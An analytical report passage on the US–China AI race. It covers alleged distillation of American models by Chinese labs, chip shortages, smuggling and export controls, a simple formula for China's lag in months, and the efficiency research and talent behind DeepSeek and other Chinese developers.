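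DeepSeek-V3's answer is poor evidence, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's name from ordinary web pages. Qwen-Max's answer is somewhat better evidence. Conversations with Claude were probably much rarer on the web than conversations with ChatGPT, so a model was less likely to learn Claude's name by accident. But we can't tell from a single wrong answer whether Alibaba trained on a thousand Claude replies or a hundred million.

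US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government found American models' watermarks in many Chinese models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, and it can carry over to another model trained on that text. It would be harder to dismiss than a model giving the wrong name for itself, because the watermark's owner can test for it and calculate how likely the pattern is to appear by chance. Cheung cites only a CNBC report for Bessent's claim, and no test results. Watermarked text can also enter a model's training data unintentionally, through web pages.

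### The replies from China

DeepSeek has given the most specific answer. In its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, it denied deliberately adding outputs from OpenAI's models to its base model's training data. The agencies allege an organised campaign from late 2024, which conflicts with DeepSeek's account of R1. Peer review gives some assurance about the paper's methods, but reviewers don't normally audit a company's training data. Anthropic's February disclosure is easier to reconcile with the paper because it gives no dates for DeepSeek's requests, which may well have been for a later model.

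Mahmood testified to Congress in April that DeepSeek had itself described using external data to improve R1. But the worked examples that the R1 paper describes came from DeepSeek's own models.

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters or the Chinese state newspaper Global Times about the June letter. It did deny a separate allegation about chip supply, according to SCSP. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Their silence leaves Anthropic's figures without a detailed challenge, but it isn't an admission, particularly for companies facing possible sanctions.

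PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". Chinese officials took a softer line in private at the July talks in Chengdu. According to the American official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Chinese scholars have mostly attacked the way Americans describe the practice. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American critics apply a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley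 built the early models Alpaca and Vicuna from the output of GPT models, and few people called it theft. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated books.

The Fudan scholars also say that American companies distil Chinese models. Their example is Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor that turned out to be built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. Cursor did depend on Chinese work, but building on a model's weights isn't distillation. Moonshot had also published those weights for anyone to use, while Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude at all.

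These objections have some force against the view that distillation is wrong in itself, which Anthropic doesn't hold either, but they don't address whether the companies sent the requests. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose paper Cheung discusses, goes further and argues that the American companies' terms are practically unenforceable. Han wants Beijing to create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. Such a licence would have little point unless Chinese developers had a use for the models' answers.

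## Compute: whether extraction can make up for fewer chips

Chinese developers have perhaps a tenth of the compute of the American companies they are trying to match. Training on American models' answers, known as distillation, probably makes up for only part of that shortage, because it saves compute in some parts of the work and very little in others. On rough assumptions, Chinese developers would lag by seven months if all their advantages, including distillation, made their compute two or three times as productive.

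### Which work distillation saves

Developers need compute to run experiments, train the model they will release and serve it to users. Experiments use the most compute. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which are short of chips, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A team can learn from a rival's answers what a good solution looks like, which spares it some experiments, but it still has to use its own chips to find out which model design, data mixture or RL settings will work at a larger scale.

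The saving in training can be enormous. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and a model performs roughly two operations per weight in use for every token it writes. Writing the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 therefore takes about

2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations

which is less than a ten-thousandth of what R1's training took. Training costs about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a student with 32 billion weights on that text takes another 8 × 10²⁰. For this small amount of computing, the student gets much of the reasoning ability that the teacher's developer spent thousands of times more to produce. But somebody still has to pre-train the student's base model, and a rival's answers save little of that.

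Distillation can reduce the number of chips needed to serve each customer if it lets a company offer a smaller model than it otherwise could. But it doesn't reduce the number of customers, and a company whose product succeeds may have to move chips from research to serving them.

### How large the shortage is

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap for OpenAI. If the two Chinese companies spent similar amounts, each spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did. Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses and presumably have larger budgets, so ten is only a rough figure for the ratio between an American leader and a Chinese follower.

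American spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chinese companies would struggle to keep pace even if they could buy every chip they wanted. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

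Comparisons between countries usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Since that year, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and finds that it has fallen over time. Smuggled chips probably account for much of the difference.

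Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much compute. Huawei's bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and keeps it supplied with data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

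Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore have more than a million. Colossus 2 has more compute than all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes an even stronger claim, that a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a hundredfold rise would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's output for 2026. Both sources put Huawei far behind, but Epoch explains its calculations in more detail and estimates a much smaller gap.

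### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The methods gave fairly close figures, 530,000 and 700,000, but the 90% range for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Authorities and journalists may have detected anywhere from a tenth to four fifths of the trade.

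In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China. Trade statistics suggest another large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

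No public figure exists for how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling, based on how much capacity American cloud providers have left after supplying American laboratories. If the actual amount were close to that ceiling, China's shortage would be far smaller than the chip counts suggest.

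ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points to the low end of that range. It puts China's total, including foreign clouds, at about 2.7 million by counting supply and 2.8 million by adding up what Chinese AI companies need, though its author says the second count involves a lot of guesswork. If Epoch's estimates are right, about 1.9 million of those are inside China and roughly 800,000 are rented abroad.

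### The export rules since November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips abroad even though they couldn't freely import them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed that on 19 November. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China now needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

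"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of peak arithmetic speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. If 760 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would take

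4 × 10²⁴ / (760 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 13 million seconds

or about five months, to repeat the training of R1, a model from January 2025. That is far too slow for a frontier model but useful for small experiments. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a big training run between sites. Unconnected experiments would be easier to spread around.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, and it may be hard to verify that chips rented for recommendations are used only for that. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Chips going to American-owned companies in those countries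 are exempt if the exporter reports them. The same document formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model weights, which the government had never enforced.

Direct sales to China also need a licence. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the number it ships to US customers, and requires the buyer to check who uses the chips remotely. However, permission has not guaranteed sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Beijing is probably part of the reason. According to Epoch AI, it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington lifted its own restrictions in July 2025.

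### From a tenfold shortage to a lag in months

A simple model based on effective compute shows how a shortage of chips could translate into a lag. Suppose that the leader has ten times the follower's compute, that the follower gets *m* times as much from each unit of it, and that the frontier's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year. The follower then has *m*/10 of the leader's present effective compute. The leader itself had 1/*g*^*L* of its present amount *L* years ago, so the follower is level with the leader of *L* years ago when *m*/10 = 1/*g*^*L*. Solving for *L* gives

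lag in years = ln(10/*m*) / ln(*g*)

If compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold each year, *g* = 12. With no efficiency advantage (*m* = 1), the follower's lag is 2.30/2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If the follower gets three times as much from its compute (*m* = 3), the lag is about 6 months.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much more efficiently a follower uses its compute. In seven months, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 12^(7/12), or 4.3. A follower seven months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute must therefore be getting about 2.3 times (10/4.3) as much from each unit as the leader does. That figure covers all the follower's advantages, including distillation, published American research and its own better methods, so distillation's share could be much smaller.

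This is only an illustration, and it relies on several assumptions:

- Ability depends only on effective compute, in the same way for both sides.
- Both sides put the same share of their compute into their best models.
- The tenfold ratio, *m* and *g* have all been steady.
- The follower's advantage is the same for every kind of ability.
- A Chinese chip delivers as much of its peak speed in practice as an American one.

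None of these is quite true. Kimi K3 matched American models on some coding tests but was far behind them in cyberattacks, so a single *m* can't describe it.

The value of *g* is also uncertain. Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI grows three- to fourfold a year, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Neither figure exactly measures growth in training compute, because spending also covers serving and each dollar buys more computing every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast methods improve, ranging from about 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. A reasonable middle value for *g* is 3.5 × 3, or 10.5.

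| Growth in effective compute per year (*g*) | Lag if *m* = 1 | Lag if *m* = 3 | *m* implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (2.5 × 2.8) | 14 months | 7 months | 3.2 |
| 10.5 (3.5 × 3) | 12 months | 6 months | 2.5 |
| 12 (4 × 3) | 11 months | 6 months | 2.3 |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 10 months | 5 months | 2.0 |

The result depends more on the compute ratio than on *g*. With *g* at 10.5, a sevenfold compute gap, like the one between the two countries, would imply an *m* of only 1.8. A twentyfold gap, which is closer to Anthropic's lead over MiniMax or Zhipu alone, would imply 5.1. Until outsiders know how much compute Chinese developers rent, they can't tell whether those developers are remarkably efficient or just have more compute than they appear to.

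The ratio may also be growing. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's 2.5-fold, the ratio would grow 1.6-fold a year, and the lag would lengthen by ln(1.6)/ln(10.5) years, or about 2.4 months, each year. The follower could prevent this only if its efficiency advantage also grew 1.6-fold a year. A fixed saving from distillation would shorten the lag once but would not stop it growing. In April Epoch AI guessed that the overall ratio had not changed much but thought it could grow as American companies finished their new data centres.

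### Whether compute decides the outcome

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, a method that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the follower needs an advantage that the leader lacks. Its own research is unlikely to provide one, because testing ideas takes compute and some of the best ideas save more compute at larger scale. Each side can copy the other's methods, and a follower that understood a new American method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation does favour the follower, but Epoch roughly estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

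This argument is weakest on research. Epoch points out that Google and OpenAI, which both had a lot of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. But they also had many of the best researchers, and Epoch acknowledges that these inventions may not have needed much compute.

China's models trail by only several months, which also seems to count against the argument, since a country with a tenth of the chips might be expected to trail by years. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy Rhodium Group, rates a "G7+" group of countries as dominant in chips and cloud computing but generously puts China's AI models at parity with theirs. The formula may explain why the lag is so short. When effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a country with a tenth of the chips is only about a year behind, even without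 any efficiency advantage.

Some analysts think the chip shortage has made Chinese developers more efficient. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, who says that Chinese laboratories cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude. Attention is the step in which a model weighs each token against the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The overall saving is smaller than tenfold because attention is only part of a model's compute. If it took up half (an invented share), a tenfold cut would reduce the total to 55%, making the model about 1.8 times as efficient. Hugging Face also thinks, in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), that scarcity probably prompted many of the innovations that Chinese companies have released openly. Open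 release helps their reputation but lets American companies use the same methods, so the relative advantage may not last.

The compute needed for any given ability also keeps falling. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the least training compute used to reach a given level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a level of ability needs only a tenth of the original compute after about seven to ten months, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could match an existing American model within that time. This fits the observed lag well, but it doesn't rule out distillation as the cause, because some of the models that set these minimums may have trained on stronger models' answers. The follower would also still be behind the newer models the leader had built in the meantime.

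### Chips that serve well but train badly

Counting chips by peak speed may understate what China can do with its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Chinese chips compete seriously in serving models but fall short in training them. A company that moves its serving to Huawei chips can keep its Nvidia chips for research. If serving had taken up half of its Nvidia chips (again an invented share), the move would double the number left for training and experiments.

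DeepSeek has made roughly this split. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company tried to train its V4 model on Ascend chips, failed and went back to Nvidia, which significantly delayed the release. It uses Huawei chips to serve the finished model. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, whose training documents mention Ascend chips, though for at least 40% of top models there is no indication of what hardware the developers used. The best counterexample may be the food-delivery company Meituan. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is right, training at that scale on domestic hardware is already possible, though not necessarily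 efficient.

Serving chips could be particularly useful for RL, since most of its compute goes into generating the model's attempts. Reading a prompt mainly requires arithmetic, but writing an answer requires the chip to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed for reading prompts, apparently because the company lacked fast memory. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the newer 950DT and 8 for Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026. Huawei's most plentiful new chip is therefore poorly suited to generating attempts, the part of RL that distillation can't replace.

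### How chip controls and distillation affect each other

In the formula, halving the follower's compute has the same effect as halving its efficiency, so chip sales can be compared with distillation. With *g* at 10.5, either adds about 3.5 months to the lag. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so on ChinaTalk's count the sale would more than double China's compute. Other things being equal, it would shorten the lag by nearly four months, slightly more than a distillation programme that doubled Chinese developers' efficiency. Selling the chips could therefore cancel the benefit of completely cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models' answers.

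The formula also leaves out how the two affect each other. A developer with few chips has more reason to buy answers, because American companies have already used the compute needed to train a model that can write them. Tighter chip controls therefore make distillation more attractive, and distillation could in turn make the controls less effective, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne.

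But a chip shortage also limits how much a developer can gain from the answers. Imitation gives RL a starting point on hard problems, but without the chips to run RL, a developer gets only the smaller gain from imitation. A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in February could keep collecting Claude's answers but would have less compute for the RL that makes the most of them. When the follower loses compute, *m* is therefore likely to fall, so the lag should grow by more than the formula predicts. Uren calls export controls and measures against distillation complementary because neither is enough by itself.

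## Native research and talent: what Chinese developers contribute themselves

If Chinese developers get two or three times as much from each unit of compute as their American rivals, some of that advantage probably comes from their own research. DeepSeek in particular has published methods that make large models cheaper to train and run, and American developers now use several of them. Chinese laboratories have done much less to start new lines of research. The main ideas behind today's models came from Google and OpenAI.

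### Three grades of research

Native research can build on published work from anywhere, as long as it doesn't use a rival's models or secrets. It comes in at least three grades. Reproduction means matching a result that another lab has shown to be possible but hasn't explained. Efficiency research means producing a known ability with less computing, memory or money. Opening a new line of work means finding something that changes what the rest of the field tries to do.

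| Work | Grade | What it built on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 (2025) | Reproduction, arguably more | OpenAI's o1 |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (2024) | Efficiency | Google's work on attention |
| DeepSeek's GRPO (2024) | Efficiency | An RL method that OpenAI published in 2017 |
| Moonshot's large-scale version of Muon, a rule for updating weights in training (2025) | Efficiency | The original Muon, from researchers in the United States |
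| DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention (2026) | Efficiency | DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention |
| The Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models (Google, 2017) | New line of work | Earlier research on translation |
| Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, data and compute (OpenAI, 2020) | New line of work | Earlier, smaller studies |
| o1, the first reasoning model (OpenAI, 2024) | New line of work | OpenAI's own language models |

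DeepSeek's R1 is the hardest to classify as original research or reproduction. It reproduced OpenAI's result that a model could solve much harder problems by reasoning at length, but OpenAI kept its method secret, so DeepSeek had to find one that worked. R1-Zero also showed publicly that such reasoning can emerge from reinforcement learning without worked examples, and many laboratories changed their research because of it. OpenAI may already have known this, but outsiders can't tell.

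### Storing less of a text

A model uses the text so far to write the next token. At each of its several dozen layers of processing, it computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information the token passes on. The model compares the new token with all the earlier keys and uses the results to take a weighted average of the earlier values. The program stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

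The cache gets large because each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, called heads, and each head normally has its own keys and values. With *n* heads and *d* numbers in each key or value, a layer stores 2*nd* numbers per token.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a short summary instead. It multiplies the token's internal representation, *h*, by a matrix that squeezes it into a much shorter list, *c*, and rebuilds the keys and values from *c* with two more matrices:

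*c* = *W*₁*h*

keys = *W*₂*c*

values = *W*₃*c*

The model learns all three matrices during training, so it also learns what the summary can leave out. Only *c* and a short key for the token's position have to stay in memory (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Not counting that key, storage per token falls from 2 × *n* × *d* numbers to the length of *c* (*Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents*, 2026). With invented figures of 100 heads, 100 numbers per list and a summary of 500 numbers, it would fall from 20,000 numbers to 500.

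*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, DeepSeek-V3 needs 7 gigabytes of memory and the Llama model needs 52. The paper comes from DeepSeek, but anyone can check these sizes because all three models are open-weight.

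The comparison with Llama slightly overstates the method's saving, because Llama has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. Per layer, the saving is about 3.6-fold. That is still impressive, because Llama already shrinks its cache by having groups of heads share their keys and values. Sharing somewhat reduces quality, according to *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), which studies how to convert other companies' models to DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention.

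Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2. Some American developers have solved the same problem in other ways. Thinking Machines, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, restricts five of every six layers in its Inkling model to nearby tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines a few attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less computation.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

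DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the RL method it used for R1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a version of OpenAI's proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Both methods estimate the expected reward so that training can encourage attempts that beat it. PPO gets this estimate from a second model, usually about as large as the first and trained alongside it. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of the model's attempts at the same problem.

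*DeepSeekMath* says this greatly reduces the resources needed for training but gives no figure. Removing one of two equally large models would roughly halve the memory they occupy during training. It probably saves a smaller share of the compute, because generating attempts takes most of the compute in RL, and GRPO needs several attempts for each problem (DeepSeek used 64). RL with GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a test of competition mathematics.

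GRPO has spread further than latent attention. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. That study uses a variant, DAPO, which skips any problem that the model always solves or always fails. Nvidia adopted GRPO for its Nemotron 3 models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training the smallest of them on 128 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each and adjustments to keep training stable.

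### DeepSeek-V4 and very long texts

Latent attention shrinks what a model stores for each token, but the model may still have to look back at every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of stored entries as well. Its model alternates between two kinds of layer.

In the lightly compressed layers, the model merges the stored entries for every few tokens into one, using a weighted average whose weights it computes from the text. A small, fast scoring step then rates each merged entry's relevance to the token the model is writing, and the model uses only the highest-scoring entries. In the heavily compressed layers, it merges far more tokens into each entry but uses all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most.

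Suppose, using invented numbers, that a text has a million tokens. A light layer merges every ten tokens into one entry, scores the resulting 100,000 entries, and attends to only 1,000 of them. A heavy layer merges every hundred tokens and attends to all 10,000 resulting entries. Ordinary attention would attend to all million tokens.

DeepSeek estimates that on a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token as the company's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, even though it uses more of its weights for each token. By the same estimate, the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computing and 7% of its cache. Short texts would benefit much less, because looking back at earlier tokens is a small part of the work there. But agents write very long texts, and so do models practising long tasks in RL. The method therefore saves compute in RL, a part of training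 that distillation can't replace.

DeepSeek also found a way to overlap calculations with data transfer between chips. This made the part of V4 that runs the experts (described below) 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating RL attempts. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips and published the Nvidia version.

The V4 report also shows how much DeepSeek drew on other laboratories' work. The model uses an attention technique that the report credits partly to OpenAI, a form of on-policy distillation for which it cites Thinking Machines, and the Muon optimizer. The teachers in that distillation were DeepSeek's own specialist models, so this was native research. In Osmonbekov's article, China's foreign ministry attributes the country's AI progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance", but DeepSeek's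 references don't support that description.

### American models built with Chinese ones

American developers learn from Chinese models as well as Chinese papers. Thinking Machines, which released Inkling in July 2026, pre-trained the model itself on 45 trillion tokens, then began fine-tuning it on answers from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This step used a small fraction of the compute for the later stages of training. Most of that compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 51.3% for Kimi K2.5. The two models had nearly equal scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test.

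Inkling's design also draws on DeepSeek's. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its weights are in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-weight Qwen model that uses all its weights for every token, although V3 has nine times as many weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few experts can receive most of the tokens while the rest sit idle. Developers used to discourage this with a penalty during training, which could interfere with learning. DeepSeek-V3 instead relies mainly on raising or lowering each expert's chance of selection, a method that Inkling and Nemotron 3 Nano also use.

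Nvidia relied on Chinese models even more heavily. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, whose fine-tuning data included:

- 3.7 million mathematics solutions from two DeepSeek models;
- about 370,000 command-line conversations, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent;
- software repairs by models from MiniMax and Alibaba;
- web searches by models from MiniMax and Z.ai;
- general conversation from Z.ai's GLM-5.

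The mathematics data alone contains more than four times as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into small models. Nvidia also used American teacher models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b for competitive programming.

Nvidia and Thinking Machines did not have to get around any access limits, because anyone can download these models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that American developers have a lawful way to learn from Kimi but not from Claude or GPT. It also cites the ATOM report's finding that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. That figure measures popularity among people who modify models, not frontier capability. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants American laboratories to sell them training rights, so it has an interest in presenting dependence on Chinese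 models as serious.

Some of what these American models learned may have originally come from American models. Anthropic says Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on them, part of Claude's ability could have reached Inkling through Kimi, though nobody has measured how much.

This evidence comes from developers that publish their methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reveal much less about how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much Chinese research contributed to those models.

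### Whether research favours the poorer side

Epoch AI accepts that latent attention and GRPO show excellent judgement about what to research, but doubts that such work helps poorer laboratories more than rich ones.

A shortage of chips might encourage developers to try new designs. A team with few chips has an incentive to save compute, and it risks less money on an unusual design because its training runs are smaller. But it can also run fewer experiments, and Epoch notes that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute.

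This last point is weaker than it looks. Google trained its best original Transformer for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which many university laboratories could have done. Compute mattered more afterwards, for showing how far the design could scale. Scaling laws, which come from training many models of different sizes, are a better example of research that needs a lot of chips.

Imitating published ideas helps followers and can be quick. When DeepMind announced how well AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, it described the method only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of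 o1's, though its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

American companies can copy Chinese methods too. Since DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies now keep most of their best ones secret, the exchange of published ideas may favour the Americans.

Knowing that an approach works does favour the follower. After o1, for example, every laboratory knew that long reasoning worked. A leader learns this from a follower only when the follower succeeds first. This may help explain how Chinese developers stay close, but it can't put them ahead. Epoch's conclusion therefore seems right for now, although Epoch allows that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change it.

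### Where the researchers come from

DeepSeek built its team mostly from people who trained in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace where the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers had worked or studied. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States.

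A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, an American research organisation, covered seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged at 53.5% (145 of 271). Eighty authors had an American affiliation at some point. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China.

Errors in the records can make DeepSeek's team look either less or more international than it is. OpenAlex mostly takes affiliations from publications, so someone who studied abroad without publishing can look as if they never left China. It can also confuse people who share a name. The 2025 study lists current DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and a pharmaceutical company. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his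 career in China. Some of the authors weren't researchers, since DeepSeek also credited data annotators and business staff. The broad finding that DeepSeek relies on Chinese-trained people is probably still right.

The studies are less convincing on whether the United States is losing its Chinese researchers. The update reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that most of the 13 with at least five years in the United States went back. But everyone in the sample had contributed to DeepSeek's papers, so it would mostly miss researchers who left China and joined Google or OpenAI for good. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. The two findings are compatible because Epoch's covers everyone who went, while the Hoover studies cover only people who worked with DeepSeek.

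Higher pay gives Chinese researchers a reason to stay in the United States. Epoch estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. American companies can therefore outbid Chinese ones for many individuals, but DeepSeek's record suggests that China trains enough good researchers to staff at least one first-rate laboratory. Neither Hoover study covers Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, so it isn't clear how typical DeepSeek is.

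### Whether copying crowds out original work

The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a model on o1's answers in 2024 warned that relying on distillation could stifle original research. A team that can get solutions from another model has less reason to work out how to find them, and its younger members may never learn how. In the newsletter Interconnected, a writer who visited leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 even suggests that the United States might keep a competitor behind by allowing some distillation, but also expects resourceful developers to eventually overtake the companies whose models they distill, whether or not those companies keep allowing it.

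Copying within China could have the same effect. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports conversations in Beijing in early 2026 in which people said that other laboratories often wait for DeepSeek's next open release, because months of their own experiments may produce something worse. If so, much of China's chance of starting a new line of research depends on one company.

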